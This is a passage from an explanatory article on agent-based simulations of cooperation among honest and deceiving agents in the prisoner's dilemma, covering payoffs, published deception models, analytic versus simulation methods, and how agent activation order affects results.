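# Agent-based simulation of cooperation under deception: design, parameter sweeps and validity

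## What does a simulation of cooperation under deception consist of?

In an agent-based simulation, a computer program runs many individual agents, each following its own rules, and a researcher observes how the population behaves as they interact. Biologists, economists and computer scientists use the method to study cooperation, in which an individual gives something up to bring others a larger benefit. In some of these simulations, part of the population consists of deceivers, which appear cooperative and collect what cooperators give one another but give nothing back. Researchers then ask whether cooperation lasts, and how that depends on the number of deceivers, how often others detect them, and how much deceivers lose by maintaining the disguise.

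An agent in such a program is a short data record. In *Information-theoretic models of deception*, a simulation study of "fake news", each agent has a strategy, a deception method (or none), a history of its last three opponents' moves, a running score and a probability of mutation. Words like "honest" and "deceive" describe what the rules do with that record and imply no intention.

The rest of the program controls what happens to the agents. Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Sandholm (2024), in *Our very first model*, a chapter of a programming textbook, name four building blocks that most models of this family share: a population of agents, a game they play repeatedly, a procedure that lets agents revise their strategies, and a decision rule for the revision. Here the procedure is called the activation order, and the decision rule is called the imitation rule because the agents below revise by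 copying one another. Two further parts are the matching rule, which determines who plays with whom, and the measured outcome, which is whatever the researcher records, usually the share of agents that cooperate.

### The game

Most of this work uses the prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) describes two robbery suspects in separate cells. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, both get token sentences on a firearms charge. Each suspect is better off confessing whatever the other does, but if both confess, both are worse off than if they had stayed silent. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation studied a game with this structure in 1950 by having two colleagues play it 100 times in a row.

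Game theorists strip the story down to two moves, cooperate and defect, and four payoffs. T, the temptation, goes to an agent that defects against a cooperator. R, the reward, goes to each of two cooperators, and P, the punishment, to each of two defectors. S, the sucker's payoff, goes to an agent that cooperates with a defector. The game is a prisoner's dilemma whenever T > R > P > S. The usual numbers, familiar from Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments, are 5, 3, 1 and 0:

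| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | R = 3 | S = 0 |
| **Agent defects** | T = 5 | P = 1 |

Defection dominates because it earns 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Some definitions also require R to be at least the mean of T and S. The payoffs here meet that condition (3 exceeds 2.5), so two agents that took turns exploiting each other would earn less than two steady cooperators.

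Whether the exact payoff values matter depends on the imitation rule. In the model by Izquierdo and colleagues, an agent compares its payoff from a single game with another agent's, so only the ranking of the four payoffs matters. If agents compare averages over several games, the sizes of the payoffs matter too. For example, raising T from 5 to 50 doesn't change the ranking, but it makes one successful exploitation outweigh a long run of failures.

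### Deceivers and open defectors

*The evolution of deception* (Sarkadi, Rutherford and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes open defectors, which do not hide their defection, from deceivers, which defect while appearing to cooperate. Both have the same entries in the payoff table because both defect. The difference affects the outcome only through how partners respond, so the simulation needs partners that act on what they believe about the agent they face. If cooperators cooperate with everybody, a deceiver is just a defector that gives up some payoff for a disguise it does not need.

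*Cooperation creates selection for tactical deception* (McNally and Jackson, 2013) models a population of conditional cooperators, honest defectors and "tactical deceivers". Conditional cooperators try to refuse defectors but fail in a proportion s of interactions, and a deceiver's disguise works with probability q (the reverse of the q below). A defector therefore receives cooperation in a proportion s of its meetings with cooperators, and a deceiver in a proportion q + s − qs. With s = 0.2 and q = 0.8, defectors receive cooperation in 20% of these meetings and deceivers in 84%.

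Models differ in which agents cooperators can detect. In *Costly hide and seek pays* (Szolnoki and Perc, 2014), cooperators recognise open defectors with some probability but never recognise deceivers, who give up some of their payoff to avoid detection. The example model below has no open defectors, and its honest agents sometimes detect deceivers.

### An example model in seven rules

This model is small enough to check with a pencil.

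1. **Population.** The program creates 100 agents. A fraction d of them, the deceiver share, are deceivers. The others are honest.
2. **Activation.** In each tick, one unit of simulated time, the program activates every agent once, in a new random order. Other orders are possible and can change the outcome.
3. **Matching.** The activated agent plays ten games, each against a partner that the program draws at random from the other 99 agents.
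4. **Moves.** A deceiver always defects. An honest agent cooperates with honest partners. When it faces a deceiver, it recognises the deceiver with probability q, the detection rate, and then defects; otherwise it cooperates.
5. **Payoffs.** The program pays out T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 or S = 0. From a deceiver it subtracts k, the cost of deception, in every game, whoever the partner is and whether or not the disguise works.
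6. **Imitation.** The program draws one other agent at random, and that agent also plays ten games against random partners. If its average payoff is higher than the activated agent's, the activated agent takes over its strategy. Otherwise nothing changes.
7. **Measurement.** At the end of the tick the program records the deceiver share and the proportion of moves that were cooperative. The run stops when only one strategy remains, or after 1,000 ticks.

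These rules make several implicit assumptions. Detection is drawn independently in every game, so an honest agent that has caught a deceiver can be fooled by the same deceiver in their next game. Honest agents never mistake one another for deceivers. Payoffs do not carry over from one activation to the next, and a partner drawn under rule 3 or 6 keeps no payoff from the game. Rule 6 also gives the imitator access to the other agent's true strategy, which seems inconsistent with deceivers being disguised. The rule makes sense only if "imitation" stands for any process that makes behaviour with higher payoffs more common, such as reproduction or trial-and-error learning.

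Let q = 0.6 and k = 0.2. Four kinds of game can then occur:

| Meeting | Moves | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Honest with honest | both cooperate | 3 and 3 |
| Honest with deceiver, undetected (probability 0.4) | honest cooperates, deceiver defects | honest 0, deceiver 5 − 0.2 = 4.8 |
| Honest with deceiver, detected (probability 0.6) | both defect | honest 1, deceiver 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 |
| Deceiver with deceiver | both defect | 0.8 and 0.8 |

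An honest agent that meets a deceiver earns 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 on average across detection and non-detection, and the deceiver earns 0.4 × 4.8 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 2.4. An open defector that every honest agent recognised would earn 1 from the same meeting. Compared with open defection, deception earns an agent 1.4 more per honest partner and 0.2 less per dishonest one.

Suppose that 20 of the 100 agents are deceivers. Over many games, an honest agent can expect about 2.5 per game and a deceiver about 2.1, but a single comparison can still favour deception. Suppose an honest agent plays ten games, seven with honest partners, two with deceivers it fails to recognise and one with a deceiver it recognises. It averages (21 + 0 + 1) / 10 = 2.2. The program compares it with a deceiver that fooled four honest partners, failed to fool four others and met two deceivers, for an average of (19.2 + 3.2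 + 1.6) / 10 = 2.4. The honest agent therefore becomes a deceiver, even though deception has the lower expected payoff. Over many activations such accidents mostly cancel out, and the strategy with the higher expected payoff tends to spread. Deception becomes that strategy when the share of deceivers exceeds the tipping point d*.

Setting q and k to zero removes detection and the cost of the disguise, leaving ordinary cooperators facing ordinary defectors. Izquierdo and colleagues simulated a closely similar case with 100 agents, each with a 10% chance per tick of revising its strategy. In nearly all runs, every agent soon defected. This result is the baseline for judging whether a mechanism protects cooperation. They also point out that all-cooperator and all-defector populations are absorbing states, because a strategy that has died out cannot come back when agents can only copy each other.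 The same holds for the example model.

Other imitation rules are in common use. In *Strategic Interactions*, an online teaching chapter with the same four payoffs and random opponents, the lower-scoring half of the population copies members of the upper half after every ten rounds. Szolnoki and Perc use a softer rule, in which agent y adopts the strategy of agent x with probability

1 / (1 + exp[(payoff of y − payoff of x) / K]),

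where K sets the amount of noise. At their value of K = 0.1, a lead of 0.2 for x gives a probability of about 88%, and a deficit of 0.2 still gives about 12%. Sarkadi and colleagues add an exploration rate of 0.001, at which agents switch to a random strategy regardless of payoff. With exploration no strategy is lost for good, and the absorbing states disappear.

### When equations are enough

For some of these questions nobody needs a simulation. The standard tool is the replicator equation, under which the share of a strategy grows in proportion to how far its average payoff exceeds the population's average. For the two strategies of the example model it reduces to

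rate of change of d = d(1 − d) × (deceivers' average payoff − honest agents' average payoff).

The direction of change depends only on the sign of the last bracket, and a few lines of algebra give that sign for every d, q and k.

In McNally and Jackson's three-strategy version, cooperation costs c and gives the partner b. Deceivers can invade a population of conditional cooperators if b(q + s − qs), minus the cost of deceiving, exceeds b − c. With b = 1.5, c = 0.5 and s = 0.2, cooperators earn 1.0 from one another. If a disguise works 80% of the time (q = 0.8), deceivers earn 1.26 before the cost of deceiving, so they can invade if that cost is below 0.26. If it works half the time, they earn 0.9 and cannot invade even if deceiving costs nothing. When deceivers do invade, they succeed only briefly. Once the cooperators are gone, open defectors replace the deceivers because they avoid the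 cost of deceiving.

The equation assumes an infinite population, no mutation, and perfect mixing, so that everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else (Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez, 2009, *Evolutionary game theory*). Relaxing any of these assumptions can change the outcome in ways that are hard to foresee.

A model with a finite population can often still be solved mathematically. With 100 agents and two strategies, the state of the example model is one number between 0 and 100, and the mathematics of Markov processes (systems whose next step depends only on their present state) can give the probability that deceivers take over. The plain example model is therefore more useful for checking the program than for discovering something new. A programmer can compare its output with the exact answer before adding anything the mathematics cannot handle.

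The number of possible states grows quickly as a simulation adds strategies and memory. Sarkadi and colleagues use nine strategies, including cooperators, defectors, deceivers, agents that don't play, and several kinds of punisher and interrogator. A population of 100 can be divided between two strategies in 101 ways, and among nine strategies in about 350 billion ways. Memory multiplies the possibilities further because an agent that remembers three moves can be in any of eight states before it acts. Mixed strategies, in which each agent has its own probability of cooperating, replace a short list of types with a continuous range.

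Network structure causes the largest departures from the equations' predictions, as Szolnoki and Perc show by studying the same game in a well-mixed population and on a square grid. In the well-mixed population, conditional cooperators and deceivers cannot coexist without open defectors. Whichever earns more eliminates the other, and the cooperators win once the cost of deceit exceeds r, which measures the strength of the dilemma. On the grid, where each agent plays only its four nearest neighbours, cooperators formed clusters, and in part of the parameter range they coexisted with deceivers indefinitely. At r = 0.3, cooperators beat deceivers at any cost above 0.3 in the well-mixed analysis, while on the grid the region where only cooperators survive begins at a cost of about 0.4. Szolnoki and Perc needed grids from 400 to 6,000 agents on a side and runs of up to 100,000 steps to find these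 boundaries.

A simulation run shows only one outcome at one setting. A repeat run with the same settings but a different random seed (the number that starts the program's sequence of random draws) may produce a different outcome. An inequality like McNally and Jackson's, by contrast, covers every value of b, c, q and s. Roca and colleagues conclude from their review that models in this field lack generality, because details of the dynamics and of the interaction change results qualitatively. That is a good reason to solve models analytically where possible and use simulation for the rest.

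### Possibility, explanation and prediction

The evidence a simulation needs depends on the claim its builder makes for it. One correct example is enough to show that something is possible. On Szolnoki and Perc's grid, with cooperators that recognise every open defector, the deceivers' share rises with the cost of deceit over part of the range. This example refutes the general rule that deceivers must do worse when deceit costs more, and data from animals or people could not strengthen the refutation. The example does not show whether such cases are common.

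An explanation has to identify the mechanism and show that it, rather than an incidental feature of the code, produces the result. Szolnoki and Perc attribute their results to a cycle on the grid in which cooperators invade open defectors, open defectors invade deceivers, and deceivers invade cooperators. Raising the cost of deception ultimately hurts open defectors, because they spread by invading deceivers. They report that their main results hold under other noise levels, copying rules and lattices. Extending this explanation beyond the model requires evidence that the same mechanism operates there, and McNally and Jackson looked for such evidence in primates. Across 24 species, they found more reports of tactical deception in those that engage in more kinds of cooperation (p = 0.010 for free-ranging animals), after adjusting for the size of the neocortex relative to the rest of the brain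 and for how much researchers had studied each species. They call this initial support, since nearly all the reports are anecdotes. The correlation also fits other explanations, such as that species with busier social lives may have more occasions for both cooperation and deception.

Prediction has the strictest requirements. The model must predict data its builder has not seen, more than once, to a stated accuracy and under conditions specified beforehand. A good fit to known data does not count, because a modeller can adjust a model until it fits. McNally and Jackson derive a testable prediction, that costlier forms of cooperation should attract more deception, but leave the test to others. The example model cannot forecast anything, because its detection rate of 0.6 and cost of 0.2 were chosen to keep the arithmetic short rather than measured.

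## How is deception written as a rule for an agent?

The example model represents deception as a single probability. An honest agent that meets a deceiver cooperates 40% of the time. Agents do not send messages or hold beliefs, and the rules do not specify what fooled the honest agent. Other modellers specify this in different ways, and their choices determine what a victim can observe, how much lying reduces the liar's payoff, how a lie can fail and whether any agent can recognise the liar afterwards.

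Carlo Kopp, Kevin Korb and Bruce Mills, who built the fake-news simulation in *Information-theoretic models of deception*, define deception as an action or intentional inaction that aims to make another party believe something false or keep believing it. Since a program has no aims, most modellers specify a mechanism instead.

### A faked signal

The closest relative of the example model is the one by Sobkowicz (2018), in *Simulations of assortative matching*, where 1,000 cooperators and defectors appraise each other before they play. Every agent emits a signal of its true type, with a strength between 0 and 1. It also has an error factor in the same range, which reflects how badly it reads other agents. The probability that one agent correctly identifies another is

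1 − (reader's error factor) × (1 − partner's signal strength).

Defectors benefit from a weak signal. At a signal strength of 0.2, a reader with an error factor of 1 identifies the defector 20% of the time, and a reader with a factor of 0.5 does so 60% of the time, the same rate as in the example model. Sobkowicz's cooperators refuse to play with an agent they take for a defector, whereas honest agents in the example model still play but defect. Sobkowicz's cooperators therefore benefit from strong signals, which make other cooperators less likely to turn them away by mistake.

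Signalling and detection both reduce an agent's payoff. A cooperator loses an amount proportional to the strength of its signal. A defector loses an amount proportional to how much of its signal it suppresses, possibly at a higher rate, since Sobkowicz assumes that faking is penalised at least as heavily as honest signalling. The loss for accurate reading is proportional to 1/(error factor) − 1, so halving the error factor from 1 takes away one unit and cutting it to a tenth takes away nine. Agents incur these losses at every encounter, including those that end in refusal. They have no memory, so a defector that has just been refused can try the same cooperator again.

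With signals and error factors held constant, the simulation agreed with Sobkowicz's equations. When these could evolve, its behaviour was much more varied. When nearly everyone cooperates, there are few defectors to detect, so cooperators that put less effort into detection get higher payoffs and multiply, and well-camouflaged defectors can then invade. In one run, the cooperators held off several such invasions, but another began around iteration 1,450, when their detection had become very poor, and defectors took over within 14 iterations. The only change from a run in which the two types coexisted stably was a rise in the payoff penalty for detection from 0.2 to 0.3. The details varied with the random seed, so the iteration numbers mean little. The mechanism is plausible, but the example model cannot produce it because its q stays at 0.6 however few deceivers remain.

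### A victim's altered memory

Kopp and colleagues locate deception in the information that reaches the victim. Their classification goes back to Borden and Kopp, who arrived at it independently in 1999, Borden while working on electronic warfare. It builds on Claude Shannon's formula for the amount of information a channel can carry:

capacity = bandwidth × log₂(1 + signal/noise).

A deceiver can add noise to a communication channel, weaken the signal or reduce the bandwidth. It can also send false information through an intact channel, or change how the victim responds to what it receives.

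| Type | What the deceiver does | Rule in the prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Degradation | buries information in noise, or makes it too faint to notice | replaces the victim's three remembered moves with random ones |
| Corruption | swaps a real message for a similar false one | turns remembered defections into cooperation |
| Denial | blocks the victim's means of collecting information | would hide the deceiver's move for one round |
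| Subversion | changes how the victim processes information | would make the victim cooperate permanently |

Camouflage is a form of Degradation, and political spin is a form of Subversion. Kopp and colleagues' example of Denial is a card player who sits in front of a bright window so that opponents cannot read his face.

They simulated only Degradation and Corruption. They left out Subversion because it usually needs a Corruption attack to prepare the victim, which would have complicated the program. They rejected Denial because it would be useless in this game. The victim would notice that something is blocking its view, infer that the other player is uncooperative, and defect, which is the best reply to a suspected defector. The same objection seems to apply to the overt form of Degradation, which also alerts the victim. The code avoids this problem because agents cannot notice that their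 memories have changed.

Suppose the victim plays tit for tat, which repeats the last move it observed, and its last opponent defected. Without deception, the victim defects. Corruption turns the remembered defection into cooperation, so the victim cooperates, while Degradation makes it cooperate half the time. If the last opponent had cooperated, Corruption would change nothing and Degradation would hurt the deceiver by lowering the chance of cooperation from 100% to 50%. Neither has any effect on a victim that always defects, because that strategy ignores memory. The deceiver incurs the full cost of deception in all these cases.

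The victim remembers moves but not who made them. A deceiver therefore falsifies the victim's record of other agents' behaviour, making the whole population look kinder or more erratic than it is. Afterwards, the victim cannot connect the bad payoff with the agent that caused it. Kopp and colleagues also let an agent inherit its deception method separately from its strategy, so a tit-for-tat player can use Corruption, whereas every deceiver in the example model defects.

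### False reports about other agents

Much human cooperation depends on reputation. One person helps another and later receives help from somebody else who has heard about it, which biologists call indirect reciprocity. This means that agents can also lie about others who are not present. The review *Four Puzzles of Reputation-Based Cooperation* notes that almost all models and experiments assume honest gossip.

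*Deception Undermines the Stability of Cooperation in Games of Indirect Reciprocity* (Számadó, Szalai and Scheuring, 2016) drops the assumption of honest reporting from an existing model. Each of its 100 agents keeps a private list that marks every other agent as good or bad. Between games, agents ask one another about third parties and adopt whatever answer they get. An agent's reporting rule specifies what it says about agents it considers good and what it says about agents it considers bad. This allows four rules: report honestly, call everyone good, call everyone bad, or invert every verdict. There is no penalty for lying, and the listener always accepts the report. An agent that tries to lie can still tell the truth by accident, as when an inverter reverses a false report it has heard.

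Cooperation in such a system needs sufficiently accurate reputations. If μ is the probability of a wrong verdict, 1 − 2μ must exceed the helper's loss divided by the recipient's gain. When the helper loses 1 and the recipient gains 3, fewer than a third of verdicts can be wrong. Honest mistakes stay well below that limit if agents talk enough, but deceptive reporting rules can spread. Számadó and colleagues started with 80% honest reporters and 80% cooperators and tried four social norms for assigning reputations. Cooperation lasted more than 10,000 generations in fewer than 3% of 6,800 runs. An agent earns nothing from reporting, whether it lies or not, so selection doesn't favor honesty, and the mix of reporting rules drifts at random until the reputations become unreliable.

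The result depends on listeners believing everything they are told. Számadó and colleagues point to an earlier model in which agents could cross-check claims and cooperation could persist, although agents in that model lied only about themselves. *Evaluating mechanisms that could support credible reputations and cooperation* considers cross-checking and social bonding as possible remedies.

Listeners are far more suspicious in *A Reputation Game Simulation* (Enßlin, Kainz and Bœhm, 2021). Agents talk in pairs about the honesty of one agent, who may be either speaker or someone absent, and each tries to be thought honest. Each agent tells the truth with a fixed frequency, set to 0.27, 0.80 and 0.97 in the standard three-agent runs. When honest, a speaker states its actual belief. To lie, it estimates what the listener already believes and shifts that a little, upwards for itself and its friends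 and downwards for its enemies. It sets the size of the shift by how much other agents' statements have recently surprised it, so that the lie has a fair chance of passing unnoticed.

A listener has several clues:

- Most liars "blush" in 10% of their lies, which exposes the lie with certainty.
- A speaker that describes itself as less honest than the listener thought is probably telling the truth.
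- A statement far from the listener's own belief is suspect.
- "Smart" listeners also check whether a statement fits the speaker's real opinion better than it fits a doctored copy of their own.

The listener estimates how credible the statement is and updates its opinions of the speaker and the subject. Lying carries no direct penalty, but it puts the liar's reputation at risk. If each lie has a 10% chance of causing a blush, an agent that tells ten lies to the same listener has about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of blushing at least once. In one run, the least honest agent built up a good reputation by praising itself, then lost it permanently after making two unguarded confessions to one listener, which repeated them to the third agent.

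Agents in this game don't cooperate or defect, so their final score is their reputation. To study cooperation, a modeller would have to add a rule for agents to help or refuse another agent based on its reputation. Enßlin and colleagues call their strategies ad hoc and warn that single runs are only indicative because the dynamics are chaotic.

### Lies about opinions and facts

Some lies aim to please. Iñiguez, Govezensky and colleagues (2014), in *Effects of Deception in Social Networks*, modelled agents with a private opinion between −1 and +1 and a public opinion, which is how their neighbours perceive them. If two connected agents share a neighbour, they tell each other the truth. Otherwise the listener receives

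τ × (speaker's private opinion) ± (1 − τ) × (listener's public opinion),

where τ measures how honest the society is. A plus sign makes the lie prosocial, a "white" lie that moves towards what the listener appears to think. A minus sign makes it antisocial. Take τ = 0.5, a speaker at 0.8 and a listener at 0.6. The white lie comes out at 0.7 and the antisocial lie at 0.1, which conceals the fact that the two nearly agree.

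The speaker faces no direct penalty, and the listener always takes in the statement. The link between them strengthens when they agree honestly and weakens when deception accompanies a difference of opinion. If the link's strength falls to zero, it breaks, and the program creates a new link elsewhere, favoring agents that have few. A half-honest population with white lies settled into two large communities with weak links between them. When everyone told antisocial lies at τ = 0, almost every agent ended up alone.

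Some of the model's results follow directly from its rules, because antisocial lies create disagreement and disagreement weakens links. Iñiguez and colleagues also class lies for personal advantage as antisocial, but their equation gives the liar no advantage, so it describes spite better than selfishness. The position of moderately deceptive agents does not obviously follow from the rules. These agents became bridges between communities, while the most dishonest ended up at the margins.

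*When Less is More* (Vieira and Fontanari, 2025) uses a simpler model still. A sender sees the result of a coin toss and reports it truthfully or falsely, and a receiver believes or disbelieves the report. The receiver ends up with the wrong answer if it believes a lie or disbelieves a true report. The sender then gains and the receiver loses; otherwise, the reverse happens. Neither lying nor telling the truth carries a payoff penalty of its own. Agents keep their roles permanently and copy agents in the same role that have higher payoffs. Because a receiver never learns which senders lie, its only defence is a general policy of belief or disbelief.

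In an infinite population, the shares of liars and believers cycle endlessly. Liars increase while more than half the receivers believe, and believers decrease while more than half the senders lie. In a finite population, chance soon ends the cycle, leaving one strategy in each role. The role with less at stake, meaning a smaller gap between its payoffs for success and failure, tends to win. The other role switches strategy faster, so it tends to settle on one strategy first, which the slower role can then exploit. The model includes no mutual benefit for deception to destroy, so it applies to the contest between liars and sceptics rather than to cooperation.

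| Model | What the victim observes | Cost to the liar | How the lie fails | Can the victim know the liar later? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sobkowicz | a signal of the partner's type | rises with the quality of the disguise | the partner identifies it and refuses | no |
| Kopp and colleagues | three past moves, possibly altered | fixed, in every game | the victim's move stays the same or gets worse for the liar | no |
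| Számadó and colleagues | a verdict on a third agent | none | only by accident | no |
| Enßlin and colleagues | a statement, sometimes a blush | risk to reputation | the listener finds it incredible | yes, as a lower opinion of the speaker |
| Iñiguez and colleagues | a neighbour's stated opinion | a weaker link | it always has some effect | only through the weaker link |
| Vieira and Fontanari | a report of a coin toss | none | the receiver disbelieves it | no |

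In four of the six models, an agent that has been deceived cannot treat the liar differently afterwards. This favours liars and makes the models a poor guide to small groups whose members know each other.

### What a fixed type leaves out

All the deceivers described so far follow a disposition set by the program. They may lose it by copying another agent, or leave no offspring, but they never decide whether a particular lie is worth telling.

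In the example model, a lone deceiver in a population where almost everyone is honest earns 2.4 per game, while honest agents earn 3. An opportunist instead uses the disguise only when it expects the lie to succeed, and otherwise cooperates for a payoff of 3. A lie that succeeds with probability *p* earns 0.8 + 4*p* on average, which exceeds 3 once *p* is above 0.55. The average lie succeeds only 40% of the time, but an opportunist that could tell which occasions were promising would earn more than honest agents. With perfect foresight it would earn 0.4 × 4.8 + 0.6 × 3 = 3.72. A modeller who tested only the fixed type would conclude that a detection rate of 0.6 protects this population from deceivers.

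A deceiver of a fixed type also doesn't learn from exposure. Even after ten honest agents have recognised it, it uses the same disguise in the eleventh game. *Social structure, opportunistic punishment and the evolution of honest signaling* instead tracks rates of deception in a simulated society with castes. In societies made up of a single caste, the rate declined more slowly for the caste that faced less punishment. A model with fixed types can reproduce such a decline only by reducing the number of liars, because each remaining liar lies as often as before.

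Few of these models include an intention to deceive. The model by Enßlin and colleagues comes closest, because its liars base each lie on an estimate of what the listener believes. Számadó and colleagues write that deception "may or may not be intentional" and require only that the signaller mislead the receiver to gain an advantage. The liars in their model barely meet that requirement, because reporting brings the reporter no benefit.

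Iñiguez and colleagues defend fixed types as a deliberate first step. They wanted to know how a given mix of honest agents and liars affects a network, and for that purpose it does not matter how the mix came about. It seems to me that a program can leave out the liars' reasoning if the question is what happens to everyone else when a fifth of the population deceives, provided that the frequency and effects of the lies are realistic.

 

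The evidence on human lying partly supports this defence. In a survey of 1,000 Americans that Iñiguez and colleagues cite, respondents averaged 1.65 lies a day, but 5% of them told half of all the lies, so a small class of habitual liars is a reasonable approximation. However, they also cite experiments in which people were two to three times likelier to cheat when they gained by it, and a fixed type cannot respond to that. The defence fails for questions about how liars will react to a change such as a fine or better detection, because imitation can stand in for learning whether to lie but not for choosing when. In *Dynamics of deceptive interactions in social networks* (2015), where lies make up a varying proportion of each pair's interactions, white lies were abundant and persistent while antisocial lies were few and intermittent. A model that assigns one kind of lie to the whole society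 cannot produce that pattern.

### Two hard cases

An agent that hears a lie, believes it and repeats it misleads others by mistake. Under the definition by Kopp and colleagues, this is not deception, because the agent does not aim to create a false belief. The code used by Enßlin and colleagues also treats the agent as honest, because it counts a statement as honest if it matches what the speaker believes. However, listeners in their model cannot see that belief and may take a sincere but misinformed speaker for a liar. Számadó and colleagues distinguish mistakes, which are random and rare, from the errors that liars introduce systematically. This distinction works for accidental misstatements but not for an honest agent that repeats a lie, because its errors are as systematic as its source's.

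Whether to count an agent that sincerely reports a false belief as a deceiver depends on what the modeller wants to measure. A study of how reliable reputations are should include the agent's reports, because they harm the listener as much as lies do. A study of whether deceivers earn more than honest agents should leave it out, because it follows the honest rule and has nothing deducted from its payoff for deceiving. The example model cannot represent this case because its agents have no beliefs.

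The other case is an agent that cooperates 99 times and then defects once. It may have planned the betrayal from the start, copied a new strategy before the last game, or made an error, and the hundred moves are the same in each case. With the payoffs of the example model, the agent averages 3.02 per game instead of 3, so waiting that long to betray once gains little unless the last game has higher stakes, and most of these models keep the stakes constant. Their agents would also barely notice the betrayal. In the simulation by Kopp and colleagues, the victim forgets the defection after three more games. In the reputation game, an agent credited with 99 honest statements and one lie keeps an estimated honesty of about 0.98, whether the lie was a lapse or the other 99 statements were made to prepare for it.

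A modeller can therefore tell from this agent's rule, but not from its behaviour alone, whether it is a deceiver. If the rule is to cooperate until the stakes exceed some value and then defect, the earlier cooperation was meant to create a false expectation, and the agent fits the definition from its first move. A modeller who cannot read the rule can run the same agent again with lower stakes in the last game. An agent with this rule will then cooperate, while one that errs at random will keep erring at the same rate.

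## Does it matter in what order the agents act?

A modeller who has written the rules for honest agents and deceivers must also choose when each agent applies them. The computer processes agents one after another, so later agents can react to changes that earlier ones have just made, or the changes can take effect only after every agent has finished. On some grids this choice alone determines whether cooperation survives, but in many other models it changes almost nothing.

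### Ways to run a tick

Under synchronous activation, the program makes two passes through the population. In the first, each agent plays, compares payoffs and stores its next strategy without using it. In the second, all agents adopt their stored strategies together. Every agent responds to the same past state, so the order in which the program processes them makes no difference.

The example model uses shuffled activation, in which all 100 agents act once per tick in a new random order. Each agent's switch takes effect immediately, so the next agent faces a slightly different population. The number of other activations between an agent's consecutive turns ranges from zero, if it comes last in one tick and first in the next, to 198, if it comes first and then last.

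Random-draw activation has no queue. The program draws one agent, lets it act, puts it back and draws again, and a tick is 100 draws. Each draw misses a given agent with probability 0.99, so the probability that the agent never acts in a tick is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.366. The probability that it acts exactly once is 100 × 0.01 × 0.99⁹⁹, or about 0.370, which leaves 0.264 for acting more than once. In an average tick, about 37 agents never act, 37 act once and 26 act at least twice. These shares hardly depend on the size of the population, because the first two approach 1/e (0.368) as it grows. The inequality evens out over longer periods. After ten ticks, an agent has acted ten times on average, with a standard deviation of about three, and the chance that it has never acted is about 1 in 23,000.

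Radax and Rengs (2010), in *Timing matters*, give a reason for such uneven turns. Random draws closely imitate a population in which each agent has its own clock that goes off at random moments, and they impose less structure on the results than any queue does.

Partial updating lies between synchronous and one-at-a-time activation. In each tick every agent updates with probability α, and those that update all respond to the same past state. At α = 1 this is synchronous activation. At α = 0.1, about ten of 100 agents update per tick and an agent waits ten ticks on average. A variant fixes the number of agents that update. In *Evolution of Cooperation and Coordination in a Dynamically Networked Society*, Pestelacci, Tomassini and Luthi (2008) mostly drew ten of their 1,000 agents at a time, with replacement, and counted 100 of these small steps as one large step. They considered both extremes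 unrealistic, since perfect simultaneity needs a global clock and a strict one-at-a-time sequence seems just as arbitrary.

A program can also go through its agents in the same order every tick. This scheme is the easiest to write, and programmers sometimes use it by accident. It can give the agents at the start of the list a lasting advantage or disadvantage.

### One scheme, several names

Researchers have never agreed on what to call these schemes, as Fatès (2014) remarks in *A guided tour of asynchronous cellular automata*, a survey of work on grids of cells that change state by local rules. The economist Robert Axtell calls shuffled activation "uniform" and random-draw activation "random". In his textbook on agent-based models, Nigel Gilbert calls shuffled activation "random asynchronous".

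The activation method can change a model's results substantially. Radax and Rengs report that Axtell's model of how firms form closely matched American data on firm sizes and growth rates when it activated agents by random draw. When he switched to shuffled activation, the relation between a firm's size and its growth rate reversed. Anyone who rebuilt the model and took "random" to mean "in random order" would have got the wrong result, even if the rest of the code was correct.

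The same mistake is easy to make in Mesa, a Python library for agent-based simulation. Its older versions had a scheduler named RandomActivation, which shuffled the agents and activated each of them once. Mesa 3 replaced the schedulers with methods that a modeller calls directly on the set of agents. One of its example programs, *Demographic Prisoner's Dilemma on a Grid*, offers three orders. "Random" calls `shuffle_do`, which shuffles the agents and activates each one, as RandomActivation did. "Sequential" calls `do`, which activates them in a fixed order. "Simultaneous" calls `do("step")`, in which every agent chooses its next move, and then `do("advance")`, in which every agent adopts it.

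| Term used here | Other names | Option in the Mesa example |
|---|---|---|
| Synchronous | simultaneous, parallel | Simultaneous |
| Shuffled | uniform, random order, random asynchronous | Random |
| Random-draw | random, fully asynchronous, sequential | none |
| Partial updating | semi-synchronous, α-asynchronous | none |
| Fixed order | sequential, line-by-line | Sequential |

"Random" and "sequential" each refer to two different schemes, so neither word is enough to rebuild a model from.

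### A pattern that vanished

The best-known dispute over activation began with a simulation that Martin Nowak and Robert May published in *Nature* in 1992. They put pure cooperators and pure defectors on a square grid, without memory or any means of recognising each other. In each generation, every agent played its eight neighbours and itself. An agent scored 1 for mutual cooperation, b (between 1 and 2) for defecting against a cooperator, and 0 otherwise. Each agent then copied the strategy of the highest scorer among its neighbours and itself, and all agents did so at once. For a range of b values, cooperators and defectors coexisted indefinitely in constantly shifting patterns. Nowak and May concluded that spatial structure alone can sustain cooperation.

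In *Evolutionary Games and Computer Simulations* (1993), Huberman and Glance ran the same model with synchronous and asynchronous activation. Both runs started with a single defector at the centre of a 99 by 99 grid of cooperators. The synchronous run reproduced Nowak and May's symmetrical pattern at generation 217. In the asynchronous run, at most one agent updated at a time, always using current scores, and the average number of updates per generation was the same as in the synchronous run. Every agent had become a defector within about 100 generations. Huberman and Glance report the same outcome for any starting state with at least one defector.

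A straight border between cooperators and defectors shows how the order can have so large an effect. With b = 1.83, a defector on the border has three cooperating neighbours and earns 3 × 1.83 = 5.49. A cooperator on the border has five cooperating neighbours and also plays itself, so it earns 6. The highest scorer among a border defector's neighbours is therefore a cooperator, and the defector copies it. If all agents update together, the whole row of defectors turns cooperative and the border moves forward, still straight.

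If only one defector updates, it becomes a lone cooperator in a row of defectors. The defectors on either side of it can now exploit four cooperators instead of three and earn 7.32, while the best-scoring cooperators next to it earn 7. So unless something else changes first, the newcomer switches back to defection on its next turn.

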